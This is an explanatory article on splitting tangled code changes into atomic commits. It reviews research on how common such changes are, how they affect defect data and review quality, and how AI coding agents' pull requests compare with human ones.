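# Splitting composite code changes into small, reviewable commits

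## Commits, pull requests and changes that mix several purposes

A commit is a recorded set of edits to a project's code, and a pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project. A composite change is a commit or pull request that serves more than one purpose. For example, a programmer might fix a bug, tidy the function next to it, raise the version number, and record all three edits in one commit. Researchers also call these changes tangled, and studied them in human programmers' work well before AI coding agents began to edit repositories, run commands and return finished changes.

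### Version control in brief

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which holds the current files and their past states. Git is the most widely used system for managing repositories. In Git's glossary, a commit is a single point in the project's history, and Git stores the state of the files at that point, not the edits. Each commit links to its parent, the commit before it, and carries a message in which the author describes the change. Programmers usually use "a commit" to mean the edits, which can be found by comparing the commit with its parent.

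Such a comparison produces a diff. A diff program looks for runs of lines that the old and new versions share, and GNU's diff manual defines the groups of differing lines between them as hunks. A hunk shows where the text differs but not why. Two edits with different purposes can share a hunk if they touch adjoining lines, though this is rare. In *AtomicCommitBench*, a test of whether agents can split finished changes, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) found that 97.7% of the hunks in their data drew all their lines from a single original commit. Git also lets a programmer pick hunks one at a time for the next commit, so hunks are convenient to sort. However, as Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015) point out in *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, if a programmer changes a line twice before committing, the diff shows only the second version.

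A branch is a line of development. A programmer can add commits to a separate branch without disturbing the main one, and later merge the two. On the hosting site GitHub, a pull request proposes that merge. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it includes a conversation, a list of commits, the results of automated checks and the diff on which reviewers comment. In *PR4Code* (2026), a dataset drawn from Java and Python projects, 54% of the Java pull requests and 47% of the Python ones hold a single commit. Squashing combines several commits into one diff, called a squashed patch, and removes the boundaries between them. A team can instead submit a stack, an ordered chain of small changes that reviewers read one by one.

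Three more operations matter for what follows.

- **Rebase** means to reapply a series of commits on top of a different starting version, as Zulip's *Important Git terms* puts it. A programmer whose branch began on Monday can move it onto Friday's code this way. An interactive form of the command also reorders and combines commits.
- **Revert** undoes an earlier commit by recording a new one with the opposite edits. The command takes whole commits, as Git's manual page for it makes plain. Anyone who wants to undo half a commit has to do some of the work by hand.
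- **Bisect** is a binary search for the commit that introduced a fault. The programmer names one good version and one bad one, Git checks out a version in between, and the programmer (or a script) tests it and marks it good or bad. Each answer removes about half of the candidates. In an example from Git's paper on bisect, with 10,928 revisions of the Linux kernel left to search, about 14 further tests are enough.

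### Composite changes, atomic commits and untangling

An atomic commit serves one purpose and is complete in itself. Half of a bug fix serves one purpose but is not atomic, because applying it alone either breaks the code or fails to fix the bug.

Untangling, which means sorting a composite change's edits into groups that each serve one purpose, can be a large job. *Atomizer* (Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a composite commit from the Pulumi project that changed 24 files in 131 separate places and combined bug fixes, new features and support updates. The paper puts composite commits at 11% to 40% of all commits.

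The six-hunk patch below is much smaller but still shows the difficulty. It follows a case from Lin and colleagues in which one squashed diff combined a timeout fix, a refactoring (a rewrite meant to preserve the program's behavior) and some release bookkeeping.

| Hunk | Where | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | session.py | fixes a timeout |
| h2 | session.py | refactors an option parser |
| h3 | type definitions | changes a type the fix needs |
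| h4 | tests | tests the fix |
| h5 | version file | raises the version number |
| h6 | changelog | describes the new release |

The sensible grouping is {h1, h3, h4}, {h2}, {h5, h6}: the fix with everything it needs, then the refactoring, then the release.

Making one commit per file causes two problems here. It puts h1 and h2 together, although they have nothing in common except that both are in session.py. It also separates h1 from h3 and h4, so the fix, the type it depends on and its test end up in three separate commits. The version number is separated from its changelog entry too, but this is less harmful. Making one commit per hunk solves only the first problem. Six hunks can be grouped in 203 different ways, and twelve hunks, the median in the 800 real changes that Lin and colleagues collected, can be grouped in more than four million. Whoever sorts them therefore needs some idea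 of what the edits are for.

### Where one purpose ends

Grouping changes by purpose is usually less certain than in the example, where the three purposes are very different. Suppose the author had also corrected a typo in a comment near the timeout code. *Small CLs*, Google's guide for its engineers on changelists (changes sent for review), asks for refactorings to go in separately but lets small cleanups, such as fixing a local variable's name, stay with a bug fix. Mercurial, another version-control system, has a stricter rule. Its *One Change Per Patch* page counts a bug fix and an unrelated typo fix as two changes, and the project routinely rejects code that breaks the rule. As a rough test, the page suggests that a description containing the word "and" probably covers more than one change.

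Even the main group, {h1, h3, h4}, could reasonably be kept together or split. Google wants related tests in the same change as the code. Mercurial's rules let a test arrive with the fix or after it, so h4, the test, could be a separate commit after the fix. The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* tells contributors who update a programming interface and add a driver that uses it to send two patches. By analogy, h3, the type change, could go in before the fix if it made sense on its own.

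Changes can also be split too far. Linux kernel developers want a single change that touches many files to stay in one patch. The kernel's *Posting patches* describes a contributor who became unpopular after sending a set of edits to one file as 500 patches.

Researchers examining other people's commits also have trouble deciding which ones are tangled. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold et al., 2020) describes an earlier manual check of 63 commits that looked tangled. The researchers found that 27 were tangled and 23 were not, but could not decide about the other 13. Dias and colleagues concluded that only the author, when committing, is in a position to organize the edits best. Lin and colleagues score an agent's grouping against the developers' own commits, but they treat those commits as one reasonable answer among several, so a low score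 can mean either a bad grouping or just a different one.

### What the split buys

A reviewer has to check that the refactoring in h2 leaves the program's behavior unchanged and that the fix in h1 changes it correctly. The mixed patch has both hunks in the same file, so the reviewer must first work out which check applies to which lines. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, identify this sorting as a main drawback of tangled patches. Mercurial's developers estimate from experience, without giving measurements, that five simple changes combined often take much more than five times as long to review properly. Separate commits also let a reviewer accept the timeout fix immediately and send back only the refactoring.

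Suppose the team merges everything and then learns that the new option parser mishandles some input. With three commits, a programmer can revert {h2} and keep the timeout fix, provided nobody has since edited the same lines. With one squashed patch, the revert also removes the timeout fix, the version number and the changelog entry. The file-by-file split is little better, because reverting the session.py commit removes the fix along with the parser and leaves behind h4, which tests that fix. A careful programmer can repair the code by hand in any of these cases, but must first work out, perhaps months later, which lines belonged to which change. Mercurial's page describes a real commit that fixed a memory leak and made unrelated cleanups. The cleanups introduced a new bug, and reverting the commit would have brought back the leak.

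Splitting changes also helps with bisect, which searches the history for the commit that introduced a fault. The smaller that commit is, the less code somebody has to read after the search. If users report the parser fault only after hundreds of further commits, bisecting the split history leads to h2, while bisecting the squashed history leads to a patch of six hunks, any of which might have caused it.

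Splitting every commit in a project into three would add only one or two tests to a bisect search, because finding one commit among N takes about log₂ N tests, and log₂ 3N is about log₂ N + 1.6. Mercurial's page describes a series of patches, all written in one session to speed up a single piece of code. The first patch slowed down a different workload, and an end user found it with bisect. The developers think the cause would have been very hard to locate in a single combined commit.

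All this assumes that the code runs after each commit. If h1 is committed before h3, the version in between contains a fix that relies on a type change h3 has not yet made, and it may not load. Bisect lets a programmer skip a version that will not run, but if the fault lies among the skipped versions, the search can only produce a list of commits that may have introduced it.

### Why an agent's session tends to end in one patch

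Human programmers produced composite changes partly because they saved up their work and committed it at the end. Mercurial's developers describe this traditional rhythm as "code, test, code, test, code, test, commit". Dias and colleagues note that the alternative, committing frequently, interrupts the work.

A coding agent's session mixes purposes in the same way, but in less time. Lin and colleagues describe how an agent may try several candidate fixes, touch many files, add tests, refactor nearby code and update configuration before it returns anything. Meanwhile, the user corrects misunderstandings and adds requests, some of them for unrelated features. Commits made along the way would record the wrong turns and backtracking as well as the finished work. A single patch at the end hides the wrong turns, but also the boundaries between purposes. The usual tests of coding agents give developers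 little reason to change this, because they check whether the final code is correct, not how well the history is organized.

The figures from GitHub partly fit this account. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by humans. The median agent pull request had one commit and the median human one had two, but they changed almost the same number of lines (90 and 88), so agents made a similar amount of edits in fewer commits. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) also found that humans made more commits, and that this was the largest structural difference between merged agent and human pull requests. But the paper's totals are hard to reconcile with that finding, because 440,295 commits over 24,014 agent pull requests is about 18 each, against fewer than five for humans.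 Either a small number of agent pull requests have very many commits or the total includes something other than distinct commits, so the medians above are more reliable.

A single commit does not necessarily mix several purposes, either. Pham and Ghaleb link part of the gap to the kind of work. Pull requests for documentation, tests and code style have roughly a quarter to a third fewer commits than those for new features. A one-line correction to a manual, for example, has nothing to split. Additional commits also do not always serve separate purposes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) shows a pull request by the agent Claude Code to which developers added several commits, all to improve the agent's original code.

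## How common composite changes are and what they cost

Estimates of how often commits are composite vary widely because someone has to judge how many purposes a commit serves. In *Atomizer*, Zhu and colleagues give a range of 11% to 40%, based on five papers. Two of these papers report the same manual count, and at least three cover only bug-fixing commits, so the range is not really a rate for commits in general.

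### Where the 11% to 40% range comes from

*Filtering noise in mixed-purpose fixing commits to improve defect prediction and localization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2013) reports that 11% to 39% of bug-fixing commits also added features, restructured code or edited documentation. Overall, 297 of the 1,296 fixing commits did so, or about 23%.

In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) inspected 453 open-source changes and reported that up to 29% were composite. Herbold and colleagues reviewed the earlier counts and reported that only 78 of the 453 (17%) were tangled, so the 29% probably describes just part of the sample. It is also unclear how Tao and Kim chose the changes.

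The count that appears twice in the list comes from *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013). The researchers examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects, all with messages that mentioned a resolved issue, such as a bug report or feature request. Some messages showed that a commit was tangled because they named two separate bugs or mentioned some extra cleanup. Otherwise the researchers read the code, and they classified a commit only if they had no doubt. They usually did have doubts, because they were outsiders to the projects. Of 3,047 bug-fixing commits, they judged 298 tangled and 251 atomic, and left the other 2,498 undecided.

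The researchers counted undecided commits as not tangled in their published rates, which range from 7% to 20% depending on the project. They call these rates a lower bound, and it is a very loose one. Across the five projects, about 10% of bug fixes were definitely tangled, but up to 92% could be if all the undecided ones were tangled too. Of the commits they classified, 54% were tangled. This is probably too high an estimate for all bug fixes, because a message that mentions two bugs makes a tangled commit easy to recognize, while there is no similar clue for an atomic one. They classified every bug fix only in Jaxen, the smallest project, where 5 of 31 (16%) were tangled.

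### Counting lines instead of commits

Herbold and colleagues recruited 64 people to label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, which avoided all-or-nothing verdicts on whole commits. The commits came from 28 Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation. Four people labeled each commit independently, and a line's label counted if at least three of them agreed. The table gives the results for all 289,904 changed lines and for the half in production code, meaning Java files other than tests and examples.

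| What the line does | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Changes a test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Changes documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Changes only whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactors | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Makes an unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreed label | 14.9% | 17.4% |

Three quarters of the lines do not clearly fix the bug, but they are not necessarily tangled. Most of them in the table are tests and documentation, which often belong with a fix. In the timeout patch from the previous section, for example, the group {h1, h3, h4} is an atomic commit, even though the lines of h4 would count as test changes. A few large commits also lower the overall share of changed production lines that fix the bug. In the median commit, that share is 75%.

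The mixtures that reviewers complain about, such as a fix combined with a refactoring, seem to be much less common. Only 7.8% of the commits had lines in production code that the labelers agreed were refactoring, and only 2.9% had unrelated improvements. The real figures are probably higher, because about 30% of commits had at least one production line on which the labelers disagreed, mostly about whether it was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

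Herbold and colleagues therefore estimate that refactorings or unrelated improvements complicate the fixes for 12% to 35% of bugs, depending on whether the disputed lines are part of the fix. This is probably the best estimate of tangling in the usual sense for bug fixes in mature Java projects, and it is consistent with Herzig and Zeller's lower bound and Nguyen and colleagues' average.

Counting files instead of bugs gives higher numbers. In earlier studies, Kochhar and colleagues found that 28% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits contributed nothing to the fix, and Mills and colleagues found 32% to 50%. Herbold and colleagues applied similar criteria to their own data, including test files, and got 39% to 48%. So the same commits can yield 12% to 35% or 39% to 48%, depending on whether one counts bugs or files and whether a changed test counts as tangled.

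### Bugs charged to the wrong files

Researchers who study bugs usually collect them from a project's history. They find the commits whose messages mention a bug report and count one bug against every file that each commit changed. Suppose the option parser in the timeout patch had its own file. Because the squashed patch fixes a timeout, this method would also count the timeout bug against the parser file, even though the patch only refactored the parser.

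Herzig and Zeller estimated how much tangled commits affect bug counts by counting the bugs in each file in two ways. The first was the standard method. For the second, they ran an untangling algorithm on the commits they had judged to be tangled and assigned bugs only to files in the parts that appeared to be fixes. The two counts differed for 16.6% of source files on average, with a range of 10% to 38% across projects. On average, 17.4% of the files on the original list of the most bug-prone files dropped off after untangling, with a range of 6% to 50%. Both averages are harmonic means, which lie closer to the low end of a range than ordinary averages do.

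The second set of counts also has errors. In tests on artificial mixtures, the algorithm put about 80% of edits in the right group when there were two tasks, but only 58% when there were four. If a commit mentioned both a bug and some other kind of issue, the researchers assumed that the group with the fewest edits was the fix. But they left all the undecided commits as they were, so they may have missed a lot of tangling.

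In *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2015) then tested whether the wrong counts affect defect prediction, in which a statistical model learns where bugs are likely to be. They reported that using untangled data improved accuracy by 5% to 200% in relative terms.

To measure accuracy, the researchers rank the files by how many bugs a model predicts and by how many bugs were recorded. They take, for example, the top 10% of each ranking and calculate what share of these files is in both groups. The relative gain is the increase in this share after untangling, divided by the share with the original data, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 is a gain of 5%. The median gain was 16.4%. The researchers untangled both the training data and the test data, so the gain does not show how much better a model would get at predicting the same set of bugs.

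Models that predict only whether a file has any bugs showed no significant difference. Only 1.5% to 7.1% of the files with recorded bugs had none after untangling. Most of the other corrections changed a file's bug count from, for example, three to two, which makes no difference to a yes-or-no prediction.

The harm also depends on what the data is for. Herbold and colleagues point out that researchers can easily filter out changes to test files. Refactorings and unrelated improvements, they say, are a problem for anyone training a program to repair bugs, because the examples mix repairs with other changes. For defect prediction, they estimate that tangling affects the data for 8% to 47% of bugs.

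Herzig and colleagues thought that these problems mainly affected researchers, and that tangled changes caused no serious trouble in development. The Mercurial commit described earlier seems to be a counterexample, because undoing its faulty cleanup would have brought back a memory leak. But if programmers are mostly unaffected, that may help explain why they keep making composite commits. They are usually paid to ship features and fix bugs, and get little credit for a tidy history. Sometimes they cannot separate the work, for example when rewriting a function both fixes a bug and delivers a requested improvement.

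### The size of agents' changes

Agents now write a large share of new code. Jiang and colleagues cite a report from Google that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026. Several studies compare the size of agents' changes with that of human ones, but size is a poor guide to whether a change is composite. Zhu and colleagues describe a composite commit from the shadow-maint project with only two small edits. One changes a variable's type to stop a compiler warning, and the other corrects a function's name. A pull request that adds tests across a whole codebase can be very long and still have a single purpose.

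Studies also differ on whether agents' changes are larger than human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, by Watanabe and colleagues, compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 human ones from the same projects (157 in all) and the same developers. The median agent pull request added 48 lines and the median human one 24, though both changed two files and deleted about the same number of lines. Pham and Ghaleb's much larger sample, described in the previous section, showed almost no difference in the number of lines changed. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents' patches to be twice as large as human ones on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The agents and humans were solving the same problems there, so bigger tasks cannot explain the difference.

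Jiang and colleagues' own 131 agent patches are larger still, with medians of 7 files, 21 hunks and 350 added lines. They are not typical, because each combines an agent's work over a whole task, which could take several rounds of development, and the researchers looked for large patches with several purposes.

### How often agents mix purposes

Watanabe and colleagues also came closer to measuring tangling by labeling 213 of the merged agent pull requests and 221 of the merged human ones with the kinds of work each contained, such as a bug fix, a feature, a refactoring or tests. Of the agent pull requests, 85 (39.9%) had more than one label, compared with 27 (12.2%) of the human ones.

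This gap probably overstates the difference in tangling. The most common combinations paired a feature, refactoring or bug fix with tests. Under Google's guide, those tests belong in the same change, so many of the 85 may have a single purpose in the sense used here. The agents also wrote longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words against 56, which may have made additional kinds of work easier to notice. The labels can also miss tangling, because a pull request that fixes two unrelated bugs gets only one label.

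Refactoring appeared in 24.9% of the agent pull requests and 14.9% of the human ones. These figures include pull requests that contained only refactoring, so they do not measure how often agents mix refactoring with other work. The agent pull requests date from February to April 2025, the first months after Claude Code's release, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### Rejections and revisions

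Projects rejected 92 of the 567 agent pull requests (16%) and 51 of the human ones (9%). Watanabe and colleagues found only three agent pull requests that were rejected for being too large, about one in eleven of the rejections with a clear explanation. A maintainer closed one of the three in favor of "smaller, more focused PRs". More often, the team had solved the problem in another way. Nobody gave a reason in 59 of the 92 cases, so size may have mattered more often than these figures show.

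The study does not list mixed purposes among its reasons for rejection. It also cannot show whether multi-purpose pull requests are rejected more often, because the researchers labeled purposes only for merged pull requests.

Developers revised 45.1% of the agents' merged pull requests and 41.5% of the humans'. The revisions to the agents' work were mostly bug fixes, followed by documentation, refactoring and code style. The researchers counted a pull request as revised if it gained further commits after the first. This would miss many requests to split a pull request, since the author could respond by closing it and opening several smaller ones.

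## How change size and splitting affect human reviewers

Researchers have studied whether reviewers miss more in large changes, whether splitting a change helps them, and whether small changes merge sooner. The evidence is best for the first claim. Projects rarely reject an agent's pull request for its size, but a reviewer who accepts a large change may still have missed something. Splitting the change may not help, because reviewers still have to read every part. Small changes may not merge sooner, because a finished change can spend most of its time waiting for someone to look at it.

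### The limit of 200 to 400 lines

Guides to code review often advise against reading more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The figure comes from a study at the networking company Cisco, which worked with SmartBear, a seller of code review software. SmartBear summarizes the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers used SmartBear's tool to review every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software before it went into version control. They carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

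SmartBear measured reviewers' effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects they found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply once a review exceeded about 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Its summary leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to a chapter of the company's own book.

*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's blog post about that chapter, explains how the study counted defects. The researchers did not fully trust the defect records in the tool, so they read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but found none in 61% of the reviews.

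The main weakness is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The density of defects found falls if reviewers miss more, but also if the code has fewer defects per line, as it might in a large change that mostly moves or renames things. The same ambiguity arose elsewhere in the study. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers less critical, read a sample of the discussions, and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. It therefore took low density as a sign of better code in annotated changes, but of less effective review in large ones. Conley doubts the explanation for the annotated changes and points out that the chapter gives no data to check it.

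The limit may also depend more on time than on size. According to the chapter, reviewers found roughly 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the review, and did much worse after about an hour. If a reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour and then stops, the defect density is 75 per 1,000 lines for a 200-line change, but 15 for a 1,000-line change. In that case, the right limit is however much code a person can read carefully in an hour. That varied a lot at Cisco, where reviewers sometimes took very different amounts of time over the same code.

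SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the results, and its website presents the study alongside a testimonial from a Cisco team that calls SmartBear's tool "the best product out there". The figures may still be right, but they come from observing one product at one company, and nobody reviewed the same code in both small and large portions.

Duerschmid's course text, *Modern Code Review*, still teaches the limit as the "400-Line Rule" and supports it with a 2025 study by Mariotto and colleagues of 212,687 pull requests. According to the text, 66% to 75% of all the defects that reviewers detected were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how many pull requests of each size there were and how many defects they contained, so it does not show that reviewers are less likely to find a given defect in a pull request of more than 400 lines.

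### An experiment with known defects

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, avoided the main problem with the Cisco data by planting defects in three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines with 3 defects in the smallest change, and 233 lines with 10 defects and 490 lines with 9 defects in the two larger ones. Fifty people, most of them professional developers, reviewed all three changes in a web browser, starting with the smallest. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

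Some defects are easier to spot than others, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers caught a single type of mistake, a method call with its arguments in the wrong order. The small change had one such mistake and the 490-line change had two. Reviewers caught the mistake in the small change 76% of the time, but those in the large change only 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the mistake and whether they reviewed the large change second or last.

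Everyone reviewed the small change first, so they may have missed more in the later ones because they were tired. Tiredness is probably not the main reason, since people who reviewed the 490-line change last caught the swapped arguments about as often as people who reviewed it second. But the experiment used only three changes, so the large ones may have been harder for reasons other than their size.

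The results do not support a boundary at 200 or 400 lines. Reviewers found about 35% of the defects in each of the two large changes, although one was twice as long as the other. The shorter one had more complicated logic, and much of the longer one was moved code, so length was probably a poor measure of difficulty. But reviewers were already missing many more defects at 233 lines than at 31, and most of that range is safe according to SmartBear's advice.

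Reviewers also read the large changes much faster. Based on average review times, they covered about 220 lines an hour in the small change, 520 in the 233-line change and 1,230 in the 490-line change. SmartBear recommends no more than 500 lines an hour. Reviewers who spent longer tended to find more defects, and this was the strongest relationship among the factors Baum and colleagues examined. So reviewers may miss defects in large changes mainly because they spend less time on each line.

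The researchers could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or whether people just made less effort. To test working memory, the short-term storage people use while processing information, they asked participants to remember letters while doing arithmetic, and 45 of the 50 agreed to take this test. If overload were the cause, the performance of reviewers with less working memory should have dropped the most between the small change and the large ones, but the researchers found no clear sign of this.

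Scores on the test correlated weakly with finding defects that require information from several places in the code (0.24, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). For other defects, the correlation was about zero. In the timeout patch from the first section, a mismatch between the fix in h1 and the type in h3 would be such a defect. If the author put h1 and h3 in separate reviews, the reviewer would have to remember one while reading the other. A badly placed split could therefore make some defects harder to find, although Baum and colleagues did not test this.

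The drop in performance may be larger among developers in general. Of the 92 people who reviewed the small change, 50 finished all three reviews, and those who gave up had less practice and had done worse on the small change. The volunteers were probably also more motivated than average.

### How large reviewed changes usually are

Most changes are well below SmartBear's limit. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) collects figures from earlier studies and adds new ones for 100 popular GitHub projects.

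| Where | Typical lines changed |
|---|---|
| 100 popular GitHub projects | 22 |
| Google | 24 |
| Apache | 25 |
| Linux | 32 |
| Android and AMD | 44 |
| Chrome | 78 |
| Facebook | 92 |
| Lucent | 263 |

All the figures are medians except Facebook's, which is an average per deployed update. The studies also did not all count lines the same way, so small differences in the table mean little.

In the GitHub projects, three quarters of pull requests changed at most 101 lines and 90% changed at most 381, so a 400-line limit would affect fewer than one in ten. More than 11% changed a single line, and the figure at Google was similar. Kudrjavets and colleagues could not tell whether developers keep changes small to follow guides or because most tasks are small, since most projects did not label their pull requests by type, such as bug fix or feature.

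Averages are much higher than medians because a few pull requests are enormous. The average in the GitHub data was 584 lines, and about 0.1% of pull requests accounted for more than half of all changed lines. Such outliers may also explain why the Cisco totals average 1,280 lines per review, over three times SmartBear's recommended maximum.

Judging by Pham and Ghaleb's figures, agents' pull requests are also usually within the limit, but many of the large agent patches that Jiang and colleagues collected would exceed it.

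### The same change in one pull request and in two

Splitting a large change leaves reviewers with the same amount of code to read, so it may not help them even if they do better on small changes. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether splitting itself makes a difference. They gave the whole change to half of their 28 participants (12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students) and a split version of the same change to the other half.

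The change altered about 100 lines in seven files of JPacman, a Java version of Pac-Man that has about 3,000 lines of code and is used for teaching at Delft University of Technology. One part gave an enemy its artificial intelligence, and the other was a refactoring that moved a method from the individual enemy classes into their shared parent class. The researchers chose this mixture because developers in an earlier study had found it hardest to review changes that combined refactoring with new features. The researchers also planted three defects.

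Before the review, participants added three small features to the game so that they would know the code. One group then received a single pull request containing one commit, and the other received two pull requests, one for each purpose. Everyone worked in one session, at a time and place of their choice, and recorded their screen.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
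| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Wrongly reported defects | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

The totals cover 14 reviewers in each group, so each group could find up to 42 defects. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in wrongly reported defects is statistically significant. In one wrong report, a reviewer complained that a loop never used one of its variables, but the variable controlled how many times the loop ran.

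di Biase and colleagues give an effect size only for this result. It is a Cliff's delta of 0.36, which they class as medium. To calculate it, one compares each reviewer in one group with each reviewer in the other, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 pairs. The published figures imply that six people with the single pull request made one false report each, and that one person with two pull requests did. The person with the single pull request therefore made more false reports in 6 × 13 = 78 pairs and fewer in 8 × 1 = 8 pairs. The delta is (78 − 8) / 196, or about 0.36.

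This result comes from very few people. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for six out of 14 compared with one out of 14. The researchers also chose not to adjust for testing several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one of them looks significant by chance. Splitting may well reduce false reports, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.03 suggests.

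The experiment was also too small to show that splitting makes no difference to the number of defects found. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread puts the effect of splitting between 0.8 fewer and 0.4 more defects found per reviewer, out of three. Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting partly because they saw no harm from it, but this range includes both a fairly serious harm and a useful benefit.

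To test understanding, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with four statements about the purpose of the change. Both groups answered well. People with two pull requests rated the change as better divided, better structured and less spread across features, but no clearer or easier to navigate.

The screen recordings showed that people who reviewed the split version did more context-seeking, opening more of the related classes to see how the changed code fitted in. A sentence in the paper's discussion mislabels these people as the control group, which can make the finding look reversed. The researchers think the extra context-seeking explains why the split version had fewer false reports. This is plausible, but their breakdown only partly supports it. Three of the six false reports on the single pull request came from people who had looked at context first, as did the only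 false report on the split version.

Splitting did not make reviews clearly faster, possibly because looking for context and moving to a second pull request both take time. The median time to find a first defect was about five minutes in both groups. Finding a second defect took another 6 minutes 15 seconds with the split version and 3 minutes 42 seconds with the single pull request, but only six people in each group contributed to these figures and the difference was not significant.

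### Why Tao and Kim found a clearer benefit

In a user study by Tao and Kim, participants did better with split changes. The study asked 18 computer science students to answer questions about 12 composite changes from open-source Java projects. Each student saw half of the changes as an ordinary list of files and the other half with the edits grouped by purpose, which a tool had done. Every change was shown as a list to some students and in groups to others.

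The students scored 18% higher on average with the grouped edits than with the list of files (9.40 compared with 7.94, p = 0.01). They took slightly longer with the groups, averaging 40.6 minutes compared with 35.9. Tao and Kim found that grouping did not save time. They did not test whether it slowed the students down, but they suspect that the students needed a while to get used to the groups.

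The two studies do not really conflict, because they measured different things. Tao and Kim mostly asked students what a change did, for example whether a change that added validity checks also addressed any other issue. A student who sees the edits already sorted by purpose has been given much of the answer. di Biase and colleagues asked people to find errors in the code, and an error in a loop can be just as hard to see after the refactoring is moved to a separate change. So splitting could help reviewers understand a change's purpose without helping them find bugs.

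di Biase and colleagues also tested understanding, but their test was probably too easy to show a benefit. Their participants had just spent time programming in a small game, the change had only two purposes, and people in both groups could answer the questions. Tao and Kim's students had to understand 12 changes to several larger projects, and some of those changes had three or more parts.

Tao and Kim's study was also better at detecting small differences because each student worked with both kinds of display, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with each. Di Biase and colleagues compared two groups of 14 people, whose abilities may have varied a lot.

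Tao and Kim's study is biased in favor of splitting, however. They used only changes that their tool had split the same way human judges did, as it had for 54 of the 78 they tried. The result therefore shows the effect of good splits. A tool that separated the timeout fix from the type it needs might do more harm than good, and Tao and Kim left the effect of bad splits to later work.

Their students also saw all the groups for a change on one website, while di Biase and colleagues' participants had to close one pull request and open another. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing related edits together, which does not require separate reviews. Baum and colleagues tested a version of this idea by showing reviewers the parts of their large changes in different orders, the better of which kept related parts close together. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the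 better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but results varied so much between reviewers that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

Professional developers also seem to like split changes. *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) describes ChgCutter, a tool that software engineers at PayPal found helpful for understanding and checking composite changes. Two people who reviewed the single pull request in di Biase and colleagues' experiment asked, unprompted, for its two parts to be separated. These preferences matter, but reviewers can prefer split changes without finding more bugs in them.

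Human programmers wrote the code in all these experiments, and the changes that people reviewed in split form were small. They averaged 38 changed lines in Tao and Kim's experiment and had about 100 in di Biase and colleagues'. Both sizes are below the point at which SmartBear would recommend a split, and far below the size of the agent patches that Jiang and colleagues studied. Splitting might help more with larger patches, particularly if reviewers can take a break between the parts, but neither experiment tested this.

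### Whether small changes merge faster

Kudrjavets and colleagues conclude in their abstract that a pull request's size and its time to merge are unrelated. They compared the number of changed lines with the time from opening to merging for 845,316 merged pull requests, taken from ten projects in each of ten programming languages. They also examined 401,790 reviews from eight projects that use the code review systems Gerrit or Phabricator.

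Their results actually show a weak relationship, with larger pull requests taking somewhat longer to merge. The researchers ranked the GitHub pull requests by size and by time to merge, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.26. This means roughly that, of two pull requests picked at random, the larger would take longer about 59% of the time. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python, and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the projects on the other two systems. With this much data, chance is not a plausible explanation for the relationship.

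The researchers' practical conclusion still seems right for individual pull requests. Authors should not expect a smaller pull request to merge much sooner, because other things affect merge time more. The median GitHub pull request took about 17 hours to merge, while people in the experiments above reviewed 100 lines in about a quarter of an hour and 490 lines in less than half an hour. The projects and tasks were different, but if actual reviews take anywhere near this long, most of the 17 hours must go to waiting, automated tests and revisions, and halving the number of lines would save only a few minutes of reading.

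An earlier study of the Linux kernel, which Kudrjavets and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. In that study, patch size was linked to review time, but not to how long the patch then took to reach the main code. Other studies they cite have conflicting results on whether smaller changes go through faster.

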